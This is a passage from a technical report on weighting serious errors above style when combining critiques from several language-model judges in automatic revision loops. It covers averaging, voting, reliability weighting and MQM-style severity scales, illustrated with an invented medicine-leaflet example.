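# Weighting serious errors above style when combining critiques from several automatic judges

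## How automatic judges guide the revision of a draft

An automatic judge is a language model or other program that evaluates a text and returns a score, a written critique or both. Developers use these judges to grade essays, compare chatbots and check translations. They also use them to improve a text before anyone reads it. One model writes a draft, several judges criticise it, and a model rewrites it in response. The faults the judges find vary widely in severity. For example, a summary of a medicine leaflet may contain a wrong dose and a clumsy sentence, but only the wrong dose is likely to hurt a patient who relies on the summary. Severity weighting is meant to make the wrong dose count for more than the clumsy sentence in the draft's score, in the decision to accept it and in the instructions for rewriting it.

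### The revision loop

A panel of several judges evaluates the same draft and returns scores and critiques. A critique is a list of issues, each of which is an alleged fault with its place in the text and the reason it is a fault. An aggregation rule then combines the judges' outputs into a single score, decision or list. A reviser, which may be the model that wrote the draft or a different one, rewrites the text in response. The process then either ends or repeats with the new draft.

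*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines such a loop. In each round, a checker returns a verdict and a list of every requirement the draft still violates. The reviser works from the task, the current draft, that list and a record of earlier rounds. The verdict is the product of yes-or-no checks, each scored 1 or 0, so a single unmet requirement makes it 0. The loop ends at the first draft with a verdict of 1, or after eight revisions.

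The checkers were ordinary programs that counted words and looked for required phrases, so the list of violations was complete and correct, which is not guaranteed with a panel of language models. Even so, average success across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for the weakest of 19 models to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. A weak reviser can therefore fail even with perfect instructions, and unsuccessful runs often returned to an exact copy of an earlier draft. For the strongest models, the quality of the instructions seems to limit success more than the ability to revise. However, the tasks were mechanical, and meeting a word count takes a different skill from correcting a reversed meaning.

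A loop that stops when its judge approves the draft is limited by the judge's ability to find faults, so the decision to stop is less reliable when the judge is itself a language model. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write, criticise and rewrite for at most four rounds or until a task-specific criterion was met. On mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and the gains were close to zero. *ATLAS* (2026) describes the same weakness. The model that gives feedback often approves the first draft, so on most questions the loop ends before any revision.

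The parts of this procedure have separate histories. Marking errors one by one comes from translation, where editors correct translators' work and evaluators record the type and severity of each error, often using MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme for doing so consistently. Panels of model judges are more recent. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of several smaller models from different families judged better than one large model, at less than a seventh of the cost. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces self-revision to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model checks outputs against written principles. Self-Refine turned that idea into a general loop, and other systems divide the criticism among several models.

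*MAATS* (Wang, Hu and Ali, 2025) describes a translation system in which seven judges, one for each of seven MQM categories, mark every issue as minor, major or critical. An editor model then rewrites the translation, taking the critical issues first. The system makes only one pass. Its judges marked 41,547 issues, compared with 9,217 from a single model reviewing its own work. Some of the additional issues were false alarms, and most of those were minor.

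### Scores and critiques

A panel of judges can return scores and critiques, which have to be combined in different ways. A score is a number, or something that converts easily into one, such as a pass or a preference between two drafts, so scores are simple to pool. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes plain averaging of probabilities or votes as the most common method, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a panel whose members debate the text before they vote or average. Critiques can't be averaged, so a program that combines two lists of issues has to recognise when two judges describe the same fault, discard the issues that are not faults, and put the rest in order.

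Scores are useful in a revision loop for comparing a new draft with the last one. Madaan and colleagues needed this comparison because a rewrite could gain on one quality and lose on another, so they had the model score each quality separately and used the scores to choose among versions. But a score doesn't show where a fault is or why it is a fault, so a reviser given only a 4 out of 10 has to find the fault again. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a study of learning from written feedback, compares a critique consisting only of "The generated solution is incorrect" with critiques that go through the solution step by step.

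*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that missing information matters. It tested models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and counted the share of answers that met every criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.5% on its first attempt and 31.3% by the fifth, with no feedback in between. When it was given the checklist but not told which items it had failed, it reached 75.8%. When the feedback named the failed items, it reached 94.7%, so the model could fix most of its faults but could not find them without feedback.

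In a further test the feedback covered only half of the checklist. Models corrected the items it covered and mostly left the others alone. This bears directly on aggregation: a true issue that drops out when a program merges the lists will probably survive the revision as well. (These are models from 2025, and newer ones may catch more of their own faults.)

The wording of the critique also matters, but more for some tasks than others. Madaan and colleagues compared specific feedback, generic feedback (such as "improve the efficiency of the code") and no feedback. When the model had to reverse the sentiment of a review, the scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0 respectively. When it had to speed up code, they were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Feedback can also change the kind of edit the reviser makes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a larger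 share of substantive improvements, relative to stylistic edits, when the reviser has feedback.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested critiques from a separate judge, rather than from a checklist, a user or the reviser itself, on medical and scientific questions. The judge picked one to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight and then wrote concrete advice. One revision based on that advice raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. One of the two judges produced the larger gain in every matched comparison, so a good part of the benefit depends on which judge writes the critique.

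One result seems to count against the need for critiques. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) collected votes and written comments from finance professionals on business briefs, then had a model revise the winning briefs from the comments or from the votes alone. Other professionals, who did not know which version was which, rated the originals 6.87 out of 10, the comment-based revisions 7.33 and the vote-based revisions 7.29. The ratings of the two kinds of revision did not differ significantly.

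But the reviser in the vote condition saw the winning and losing briefs side by side as well as a number. It was told to work out what set the winner apart, so it was in effect writing its own critique. Recruitment also favoured people who could judge a brief's usefulness and clarity over specialists who might catch a technical mistake. A preference for one brief over another can teach a model to cut padding, but it is hard to see how it would help the model find one wrong figure.

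The same experiment suggests that revising a strong draft can make it worse. Briefs that started with ratings of 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Some of that drop is probably chance, since a text with a lucky first rating tends to do worse in the next comparison, but Ling and colleagues also saw needless restructuring make specific answers vaguer.

### Type, severity and harshness

An error's type is the kind of fault it is: a false fact, a changed meaning, an omission or a lapse of style. Its severity is how much it harms a reader who relies on the text, rated as minor, major or critical. A serious error is one rated major or critical. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working list of definitions, also treats type and severity as separate attributes and ties severity to the error's effect on the text's usability.

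An error's type is an imperfect guide to its severity. Factual errors are often serious and stylistic ones minor, but a wrong founding year in a passing remark about the manufacturer harms nobody, while a tangled sentence can leave a patient unable to tell which of two tablets to take at night. Judges who agree on the type may also disagree on the severity. In one translation that Wang and colleagues discuss, both the panel and the single self-reviewing model noticed the omission of the words "to where", but the panel's accuracy judge called it critical and the single model called it major.

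Some loops divide feedback more coarsely. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), one model builds structured representations of arguments and another reviews them, sorting its feedback into "Errors", which block acceptance, and "Suggestions", which do not. The acceptance rate rose from 34.6% to 91.3% within five rounds. However, the reviewer itself decided what to accept, and some of its objections were debatable or too strict.

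A harsh judge tends to score low whatever the draft. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and the most lenient models were 219 points apart on the same essays. Yet the models' correlations with human scores all lay between .47 and .56, so they were about equally good at telling better essays from worse ones.

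Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, separate a text's quality from a judge's harshness with a statistical model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model. When a judge rates a summary from 1 to 5 on a dimension such as coherence, the odds of a rating of c + 1 as against c follow

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality − harshness − dimension − threshold

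In this model, quality belongs to the summary and harshness to the judge. The dimension term is higher where good marks are harder to get, and the threshold is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. Because many judges rate the same 1,600 summaries, the model can separate a summary's low quality from a judge's harshness. Both papers call this harshness "severity", the usual word in educational testing. This report uses "severity" only for errors, because a harsh judge may give a 4 to a draft whose worst fault is long sentences.

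### Two summaries of a medicine leaflet

In an invented example used throughout, a fact judge, a style judge and a general judge each score two summaries of the same medicine leaflet out of 10. Draft A has "twice a day" where the leaflet has "once a day", but is otherwise well written. Draft B is accurate but has five minor style faults.

| Judge | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact judge | 4 | 9 |
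| Style judge | 9 | 5 |
| General judge | 8 | 6 |

The panel also returns five reports on Draft A.

| Judge | Report on Draft A | Severity label |
|---|---|---|
| Fact judge | The dose is wrong: "twice a day" should be once a day | Critical |
| Style judge | Sentence 4 is too long | Minor |
| Style judge | A word is repeated | Minor |
| General judge | Sentence 4 is hard to follow | Minor |
| General judge | The storage temperature is missing | Major |

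Only the fact judge flagged the dose. The general judge missed it and gave the draft an 8. Two judges reported sentence 4, in different words. The report about the storage temperature is a false critique, a reported issue that is not a fault, because Draft A does give the temperature. It is still labeled major because a severity label records how much harm the alleged fault would do if it were real.

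## How averaging and majority voting hide a serious error

The simplest way to choose between the two leaflet summaries is to average the three judges' scores. Draft A, which tells patients to take double the correct dose, gets (4 + 9 + 8) / 3 = 7.0, and Draft B, which is accurate, gets (9 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 6.67. A loop that keeps the higher-scoring draft therefore keeps Draft A. If the loop accepts any draft with a mean of 7, it also stops at Draft A without correcting the dose.

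### One low score in a panel

Suppose the fact judge would have given Draft A a 9 if the dose had been right. The error then lowered that judge's score by five points and left the other two scores unchanged, so the mean fell from 8.67 to 7.0. In general, when one of n judges lowers its score by d points and the others keep theirs, the mean falls by d/n. In a panel of nine, a five-point drop from one judge lowers the mean by only 0.56, the same amount as if five judges each took off one point for a long sentence.

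Adding judges can leave the fact judge unable to change the result. With three judges, the fact judge could put Draft B ahead by scoring Draft A below 3. But if two more style judges join and score as the first one did, Draft A leads 7.8 to 6.0, and it would still lead 7.0 to 6.0 if the fact judge gave it a zero.

The median does worse here because it resists a single odd score, which is also why people often recommend it. Draft A's median is 8 and Draft B's is 6, and the fact judge could give Draft A a zero without changing either. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges. When two of them find that an answer meets a requirement and the third finds that it doesn't, the median is 1 and doesn't show the dissent, while a mean would be 0.67. *DLawBench* defends the median on the ground that no judge gave a verdict of 0.67. It also keeps each judge's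 output, so the dissent is still on record.

Their comparison of the two rules covers 168,383 sets of three scores. The choice of rule mattered most on the two criteria that require the most case-specific professional judgment, where switching rules would move more than half of the scores by over 0.05. On these criteria, a score that differs from the other two may be a mistake, or it may be the only correct one.

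### Votes on issues

Voting on the issues can still hide a serious error, though it looks safer because it keeps the content of each report. Once a program groups the five reports on Draft A by issue, sentence 4 has two votes, and the dose, the repeated word and the storage temperature have one each. A majority vote keeps only sentence 4, so the reviser shortens it and leaves the dose unchanged.

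The vote correctly rejected the report about the storage temperature, which was false. But that report and the one about the dose each came from a single judge, so no cut-off on the number of judges can keep one and drop the other. A rule that let a minority of judges veto the draft would catch the dose error, but it would also let the judge who made the false report veto the draft.

Several judges are more likely to report the same fault when it is easy to see. Any judge that reads the draft can see that sentence 4 is long, but to find the dose error, it must compare the draft with the leaflet. Suppose, for simplicity, that judges work independently, and that each has an 80% chance of reporting an obvious fault and a 30% chance of reporting a hidden one.

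| Fault | Reported by one given judge | Kept by a majority of 3 | Kept by a majority of 9 | Reported by at least one of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Hidden | 30% | 22% | 10% | 66% |

Majority voting widens the gap between the two faults, and a larger panel widens it further. The usual argument for large juries assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong. When each judge is more likely to miss a fault than catch it, the same mathematics shows that adding judges makes the majority more likely to miss it.

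### What averaging does well

Averaging does reduce random noise. A model often gives different scores when it scores the same text twice. If the scores vary independently, the mean of eight has about a third of the spread of a single score.

Lail (2026) measured how much averaging repeated scores helps in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*. Each of 1,753 test questions came with four responses, one of them correct. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 1 to 10, and a question counted as a success only if the correct response alone had the highest score. The judge succeeded on 71.7% of questions with one score per response and on 81.5% with the mean of eight. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of that gain. Some of the improvement comes from having fewer ties, which counted as failures. Ties fell from 353 to 77 because a mean of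 eight whole numbers can take finer values than a single whole number.

Accuracy on factual questions also rose, from 76.4% to 86.7%. So a builder whose fact judge catches a wrong dose on some readings and misses it on others has good reason to run that judge several times. But these gains came from repeated readings by one model. Scores from a fact judge and a style judge differ mainly because the two judges look for different things, and averaging them treats that difference as noise.

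Averaging repeated readings also leaves a model's fixed tendencies in place. Lail compared the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini with the full model's eight-reading average. The two picked the same winner on 65.1% of questions when the mini model read each response once and on 78.7% when it read each one eight times, with most of the rise coming in the first five readings. The models still disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, and more calls to the mini model would not settle which is right.

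### Errors that judges share

Averaging across different models should help with fixed habits, provided that the models have different ones. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If r is 0, the panel counts as n judges, and if r is 1, it counts as one.

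Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, but adding weaker models increased independence, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. However, the panel's majority vote was right on only 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models, so greater independence does not help by itself if the extra judges are often wrong.

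Unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority label of 100 people as the standard. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The full panel scored 72.0% on this dataset and its best single member scored 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%.

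That seems to conflict with the finding of Verga and colleagues that a panel of small models judged better than one large model. Part of the explanation is that Kohli identified the best judge after seeing the results, and a builder who has to choose in advance may well pick a worse one. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges of correct answers, supports the more sceptical view of panels. Ten panels drawn from its five best judges scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, and one of those judges alone scored 89.55%.

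The dose error raises the opposite problem, because one judge does detect it but can be outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though that figure is inflated because 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes include a lucky guess. Still, on many questions at least one model gave the right answer and was outvoted, often by models that all chose the same wrong option.

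The scores 4, 9 and 8 average 7, and so do three scores of 7. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell a draft with one alarming score from a draft that every judge found fairly good.

### Judges that reward polish

So far the fact judge has at least marked the wrong dose down heavily, but real judges may not. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a chatbot's responses to a standard set of prompts, making one type of change at a time to all of them. For the factual change, the researchers reversed or changed one important fact in each response by hand. A model made the stylistic changes, with instructions to leave the facts alone. GPT-4o mini then compared each version with a baseline model's responses.

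| Change made to every response | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sarcastic rewrite changes every sentence, whereas the factual error changes only one. Extreme compression may also have removed things that readers wanted. But harm doesn't depend on how many words are wrong, and a judge that takes off 13% for a false central claim and 96% for rudeness ranks the two errors in the wrong order for a medicine leaflet.

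In a second test, Feuer and colleagues asked four judges for separate marks on five criteria and an overall verdict. Across the chatbots, the overall verdict had an average correlation of .999 with style and .881 with correctness. Good chatbots tend to do well on both, so these figures can't show how much weight a judge gives each.

All of these judges are from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since found the same weakness in some newer models and mixed results in stronger ones. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges mark 500 answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning that led to them. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 57.8% of the answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it, catching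 more of the wrong answers but also rejecting more of the right ones.

Every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers when they came with reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a model that writes better, than when they came without reasoning. Tu and colleagues also broke the flow of the reasoning by inserting true but irrelevant statements at the start, such as the length of the Earth's orbit. GPT-4o's acceptance rate then fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same.

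A single judge's score can also hide a fault when it adds up many criteria. Meng (2026) calls this "dimension-weight dilution" in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*. In a pilot at a financial institution, an automatic judge scored a digital receptionist's answers on eight criteria, each from 0 to 3. The average total was 23.15 out of 24. An answer that scored 0 on one criterion and 3 on the rest would total 21, above the pilot's warning line of 20.

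Four of the 81 answers did fall below that line, but the judge still labelled three of them, with scores of 15, 17 and 19, "excellent". These three are weaker evidence of dilution than Meng suggests, because their totals were already low, the error came in converting scores to labels, and people had not yet confirmed that the answers were bad. The pilot's criterion for consistency across Mandarin, Cantonese and English is stronger evidence. The judge saw only one language at a time, yet it gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency, even though total scores for the same question differed by up to nine points between languages. A criterion that the judge cannot check can therefore raise every total and hide failures on the other criteria.

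Better instructions help with some of this. Lail added one sentence to the judge's prompt that named what mattered for each kind of question. With single readings, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2% on mathematics, but only from 76.4% to 77.9% on factual questions. This would make sense if the judge already gave weight to factual accuracy but lacked the knowledge to assess it. Sunkavalli tested a remedy for the "halo" effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the marks for its separate qualities. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

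### Weighting judges by reliability

If the fact judge's score matters most, a natural response is to give it more weight. In the leaflet example, a small increase is enough. With equal weights, each judge has a third of the total. If the fact judge's share rises above three eighths and the other two split the rest equally, Draft B moves ahead.

Several recent methods learn such weights without any human scores to compare against. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, models the chance that a judge gives a text a rating of at least k as

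P(rating ≥ k) = logistic(reliability × quality − threshold for k)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each text has a quality, and each judge has a separate reliability for each dimension, such as coherence or relevance. If a judge's reliability is near zero, its ratings barely change with the quality of the text. The thresholds account for how harsh the judge is. The program alternates between estimating the texts' quality and the judges' parameters until the two sets of estimates are consistent. A judge's influence on the final score then grows with the square of its reliability.

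BT-sigma, the method that Qian and colleagues propose, does much the same for comparisons between two texts:

P(judge k prefers text i to text j) = logistic((quality of i − quality of j) / sigma of k)

The larger a judge's sigma, the less sharply it separates good texts from bad ones, until its answers are close to random.

Both methods improve modestly on plain averaging. Over 100 random panels of five judges, AGORA raised the correlation with human ratings from .543 to .568 on news summaries, from .703 to .729 on dialogue and from .434 to .439 on translations. BT-sigma raised it from .526 to .574 on the coherence of summaries and from .418 to .475 on their factual consistency, which is the quality closest to a correct dose. But the same model without the sigma term reached .479 on factual consistency, so the reliability weights contributed nothing there.

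These methods don't solve the problem of the wrong dose, because neither formula accounts for what the error is or whom it could hurt. AGORA has one reliability for each judge and dimension, and BT-sigma has one sigma for each judge. If a fact judge with a large weight takes off the same number of points for a wrong founding year as for a wrong dose, both errors lower the draft's score equally. And if the general judge had been the one to notice the dose, the extra weight on the fact judge would have worked against the correction. A severity weight should therefore be attached to the issue, whichever judge reports it.

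Learning the weights without human scores adds a further risk, because both methods have to infer reliability from patterns in the judges' own outputs. If only one judge can detect dose errors, its low scores match nothing in the other judges' ratings, and the model is likely to treat them as noise and reduce that judge's weight. Ahn's experiments include a cruder rule that drops the judge that agrees least with the others and averages the rest. On news summaries this raised the correlation from .543 to .562, most of the way to AGORA's result. But a rule that improves the average over hundreds of ordinary texts can still fail on one with a wrong dose. In the leaflet panel, this rule would drop the fact judge, because it prefers Draft B while the style and general judges both prefer Draft A.

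Weighting also can't correct a mistake that every judge makes. Ahn warns that shared biases may remain, as do Qian and colleagues. Kohli found that even with access to the correct answers, reweighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges.

### Correcting for harshness

A builder may also want to correct for harshness, since a harsh judge's 4 may mean the same as a lenient judge's 6. Adding the same amount to all of a judge's scores doesn't change which of two drafts has the higher mean. If the fact judge's scores both go up by two points, both means rise by 0.67, and Draft A still leads by a third of a point.

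Harshness matters when a loop compares a score with a fixed pass mark. In the audit of essay scoring that found a 219-point spread between judges, Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000. For 56% of all essays, the harshest of the cheaper judges gave a failing score when the human score was a pass. A correction based on 100 essays with human scores cut this share to 10% but raised the share of wrongly passed essays from 1% to 16%. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge does not correct its harshness because, as Sunkavalli writes, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Updates to a model can also change its harshness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so if a loop changed versions between rounds, the lower score could look like a sign of a worse draft.

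Sunkavalli also tested whether harshness distorts the choice of judges and found no evidence that it does. Sunkavalli ranked the 12 judges by their agreement with human scores, then ranked them again after subtracting each judge's estimated harshness. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places. The largest reversal was .029 on the agreement scale, well short of the .107 needed to rule out chance. Distortions too small for the test to detect, those below about .107, remain possible.

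## Deciding how severe an error is

A judge has to label each issue's severity before a program can weight it. Judges may interpret labels like "minor" and "major" differently, so the builder has to define them in terms that a judge can apply to a particular sentence.

### MQM's four levels

MQM is a starting point. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) reproduces annotator instructions that define four severity levels. The examples below are invented for the medicine leaflet.

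| Level | Effect on the text | Leaflet example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Worth noting, but carries no penalty | "Medicine" where the company prefers "product" |
| Minor | Does not affect use or understanding, and a typical reader can reliably correct it | A repeated word |
| Major | Makes the text harder to use or understand, but not unusable | No storage temperature |
| Critical | Makes the text unusable for its audience and purpose, and could harm people, equipment or a reputation | "Twice a day" for "once a day" |

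A judge can apply these definitions only if the prompt specifies who will read the text and why. If "twice a day" is the wrong dosage, the error is dangerous to a patient but hardly matters to a printer checking that the words fit on the box.

A revision loop needs a stricter boundary between minor and major errors. Under these instructions, a misspelling that takes extra effort to read is major, so it would rank with a missing storage temperature. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) gave their judges a narrower definition, in which an error is major if it changes the meaning enough to confuse or mislead the reader, and minor if the reader would notice it but not be misled.

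Some schemes leave out the critical level. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human translation evaluation, dropped it because its definition often depends on context and the line between major and critical was likely to be subjective. That makes sense for a study covering many kinds of text, but the builder of a leaflet loop knows the context and has good reason to rate a doubled dose as more severe than a missing storage temperature.

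*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) also uses only two severity levels, and it drops error types. An evaluator highlights each error in a translation and labels it major if it seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or reduces its usability, and minor if the style, grammar or choice of words could be better. The evaluator then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100.

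On English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a human, Error Span Annotation put 94.9% of the pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier set of MQM annotations, which served as the standard. A new round of MQM annotation did equally well but took about 49 seconds per passage, compared with 34 for Error Span Annotation. Naming the type of each error therefore seems to add little when the aim is to rank systems. But a revision loop acts on each label, so mistaken labels don't cancel out as many do in a ranking averaged over hundreds of passages.

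### Nine levels, or three kinds of fact

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rates the severity of errors on nine levels, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. Each level has a written description and three worked examples. At 1.0, a detail such as a middle name is wrong but the answer is essentially right. At 2.0, a typical reader would rely on the wrong claim, such as the wrong year for a major event. At 3.0, the whole answer rests on a wrong central claim. At 4.0, the model has made up a substantial part of the answer, such as a court case that never took place.

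Model judges used this scale to grade 21 models' answers to 10,000 factual questions, and three experts graded a sample of 519 answers. Wang measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores have little in common. It was .66 for a single expert and .37 for a single model judge. Averaging their scores raised it to .85 for three experts and .55 for two model judges.

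In a pilot, human raters could reliably tell apart only six of the nine levels, and both people and models rarely used most of the half-point levels. Wang still recommends all nine, because merging them into five almost completely changed the order of the 21 models (the correlation with the original order was .16). But that order depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get more severe, which is hard to estimate reliably. The change in order also doesn't show that a judge can place a single error on a nine-level scale. To decide what to correct first, a loop probably needs only three or four levels that are easy to tell apart.

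Another approach is to label the facts before looking for errors. Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025) do this in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step* because their judges rejected useful answers about software over small omissions, such as a release date. Their prompt has the judge compare an answer with a reference answer whose facts are critical, supporting or trivial. Critical facts directly address the question, supporting facts add useful context, and trivial facts can be left out without penalty. In the leaflet, the dose might be critical, the reason for taking the tablets with food supporting, and the colour of the box trivial.

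One experiment tested a prompt that weights serious errors above style, using 192 questions about the documentation of Databricks, a data company. A customised GPT-4o judge without the prompt matched human judgments on 85.9% of the answers. Five other models re-evaluated the answers with the prompt and matched on 88.5% to 95.8%, which is between 5 and 19 more answers. The model changed along with the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weighting.

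The method is attractive for a panel because a builder can fix the importance of each fact in advance and give every judge the same list. It is less suited to errors that don't correspond to a fact in the model answer. For example, a summary could include the correct dose and then invent an instruction to double it in cold weather.

### Judging by consequence

A judge has to rate an error by its effect on the reader, whatever its type. A wrong founding year can be harmless, even though it is a factual error. But a patient who reads "Stop the blue tablets when you start the white ones, and take them every day" could keep taking the blue tablets because "them" is unclear.

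A punctuation error can be serious. A missing decimal point, for example, turns 2.5 mg into 25 mg. Under an assessment framework from Transius, a centre for translation studies at the University of Geneva, a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and have no significant effect elsewhere. MQM's example of a critical error is a grammar mistake that changes the meaning.

Specia's guidelines for translators, in *Critical error categories and examples*, include pairs of cases that look alike but differ in severity. The translations appear here in English.

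| What changed | Critical | Not critical |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "20 kilometers" becomes "20 miles" | "0 Celsius" becomes "32 Fahrenheit" |
| Negation | "Don't buy this product!" becomes "Do buy this product!" | "I never said this" becomes "I did not say this" |
| Omission | "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" loses its first four words | "I still like you a lot" loses "a lot" |

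Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, sort critical errors into seven categories: toxic language, health and safety, names, negation or sentiment, numbers (including times, dates and units), instructions, and other serious changes of meaning. In each category, a translation can get something wrong, leave it out or invent it. Their examples are a wrong time for an appointment and a wrong currency in a contract. A wrong dose would fit under both numbers and health and safety.

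The list helps a judge know where to look, but the judge may treat every error of a listed type as critical. In one example of a critical number error, the original text complains that someone's online signature is two and a half times the permitted length, and the translation changes this to double. That error seems unlikely to harm anyone. It would be better to tell the judge to check every number and then ask what a reader would do differently if it were wrong.

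Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, measured how much context adds to the type of error when judging severity. They studied software that reads text from images, and rated each wrong character from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the reader cannot recover the original). Reading y as v had an average severity of 0.59 across their data. But when the software read "strategically" as "strategicallv", the intended word was easy to recognize. Readers rated that error 0.20, and a model judge that saw the whole line rated it 0.25.

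A repeat of the comparison covered about 85 errors in each of three languages. The judge's ratings correlated with readers' ratings at .81 in English, .66 in Vietnamese and .82 in Chinese. When each error instead received the average severity for its type, the correlations were .64, .29 and .73.

### How far people and models agree

People can agree fairly well on whether a text contains a critical error. Al Sharou and Specia had three translators for each of three languages check 100 translated comments from Wikipedia. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Average kappa for whether a sentence had a critical error was .83 for Chinese, .75 for Italian and .71 for Arabic, compared with .62, .55 and .42 for the type of error. Translators could therefore agree that an error was critical even when they disagreed about its type,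 which is another reason to ask for severity separately.

These figures may overstate agreement. Half of the sentences came from texts with features likely to cause serious errors, such as offensive language, and two of the Chinese translators may have worked together. An earlier, much larger project, with 10,000 translations into each of four languages, found low agreement.

Agreement is much lower when annotators have to find and label every error. Almaghout and colleagues compared four models with human annotators on three sets of translations. The table gives F1 scores, which would be 1 if two annotators marked all the same errors with the same severity. Two marks count as the same error only if they overlap in the text and have the same label.

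| Translations | Severity | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and other text, 2 language pairs | Major | .45 | .31 to .43 |
| | Minor | .33 | .12 to .17 |
| Web pages, 70 language pairs | Major | .20 | .10 to .24 |
| | Minor | .27 | .15 to .19 |
| Mixed subjects, 14 language pairs | Major | .32 | .21 to .22 |
| | Minor | .23 | .12 to .16 |

Models mostly came closer to people on major errors than on minor ones, which is mildly encouraging for a loop meant mainly to catch serious errors. On the web pages, though, even people agreed less on major errors. The models were not the strongest of 2026, and two ran with reasoning switched off, so a current judge may do better.

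The F1 scores combine two problems, since annotators may miss an error or label it differently. Results from Kocmi and colleagues roughly separate the two. When they compared two rounds of MQM annotation by different people, 50.2% of the errors overlapped, but only 23.7% overlapped and had the same severity. So the two groups agreed on severity for fewer than half of the errors they both found. About two thirds of all the labels were "minor", and two people assigning labels at random in that proportion would agree slightly more often than that. The comparison is imperfect because the groups used different software and one marked over six times as many errors as the other.

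Individual annotators also change their minds. When the same annotators reviewed the same translations two months later, 29.3% of the errors overlapped with ones they had marked before, and 16.9% both overlapped and had the same severity.

A judge may fail to apply a rule even when the prompt states it clearly. In the study by Almaghout and colleagues, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. The human annotators consistently followed the instruction to give translations in the wrong variety a zero, but the models gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate.

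### Expected severity

A judge that must choose one severity level discards information about its uncertainty. A rating of "moderate" may have been almost certain, or only slightly more probable than "severe". A language model computes a probability for each possible answer before it outputs one, and Nguyen and Zang use these probabilities to calculate an expected severity.

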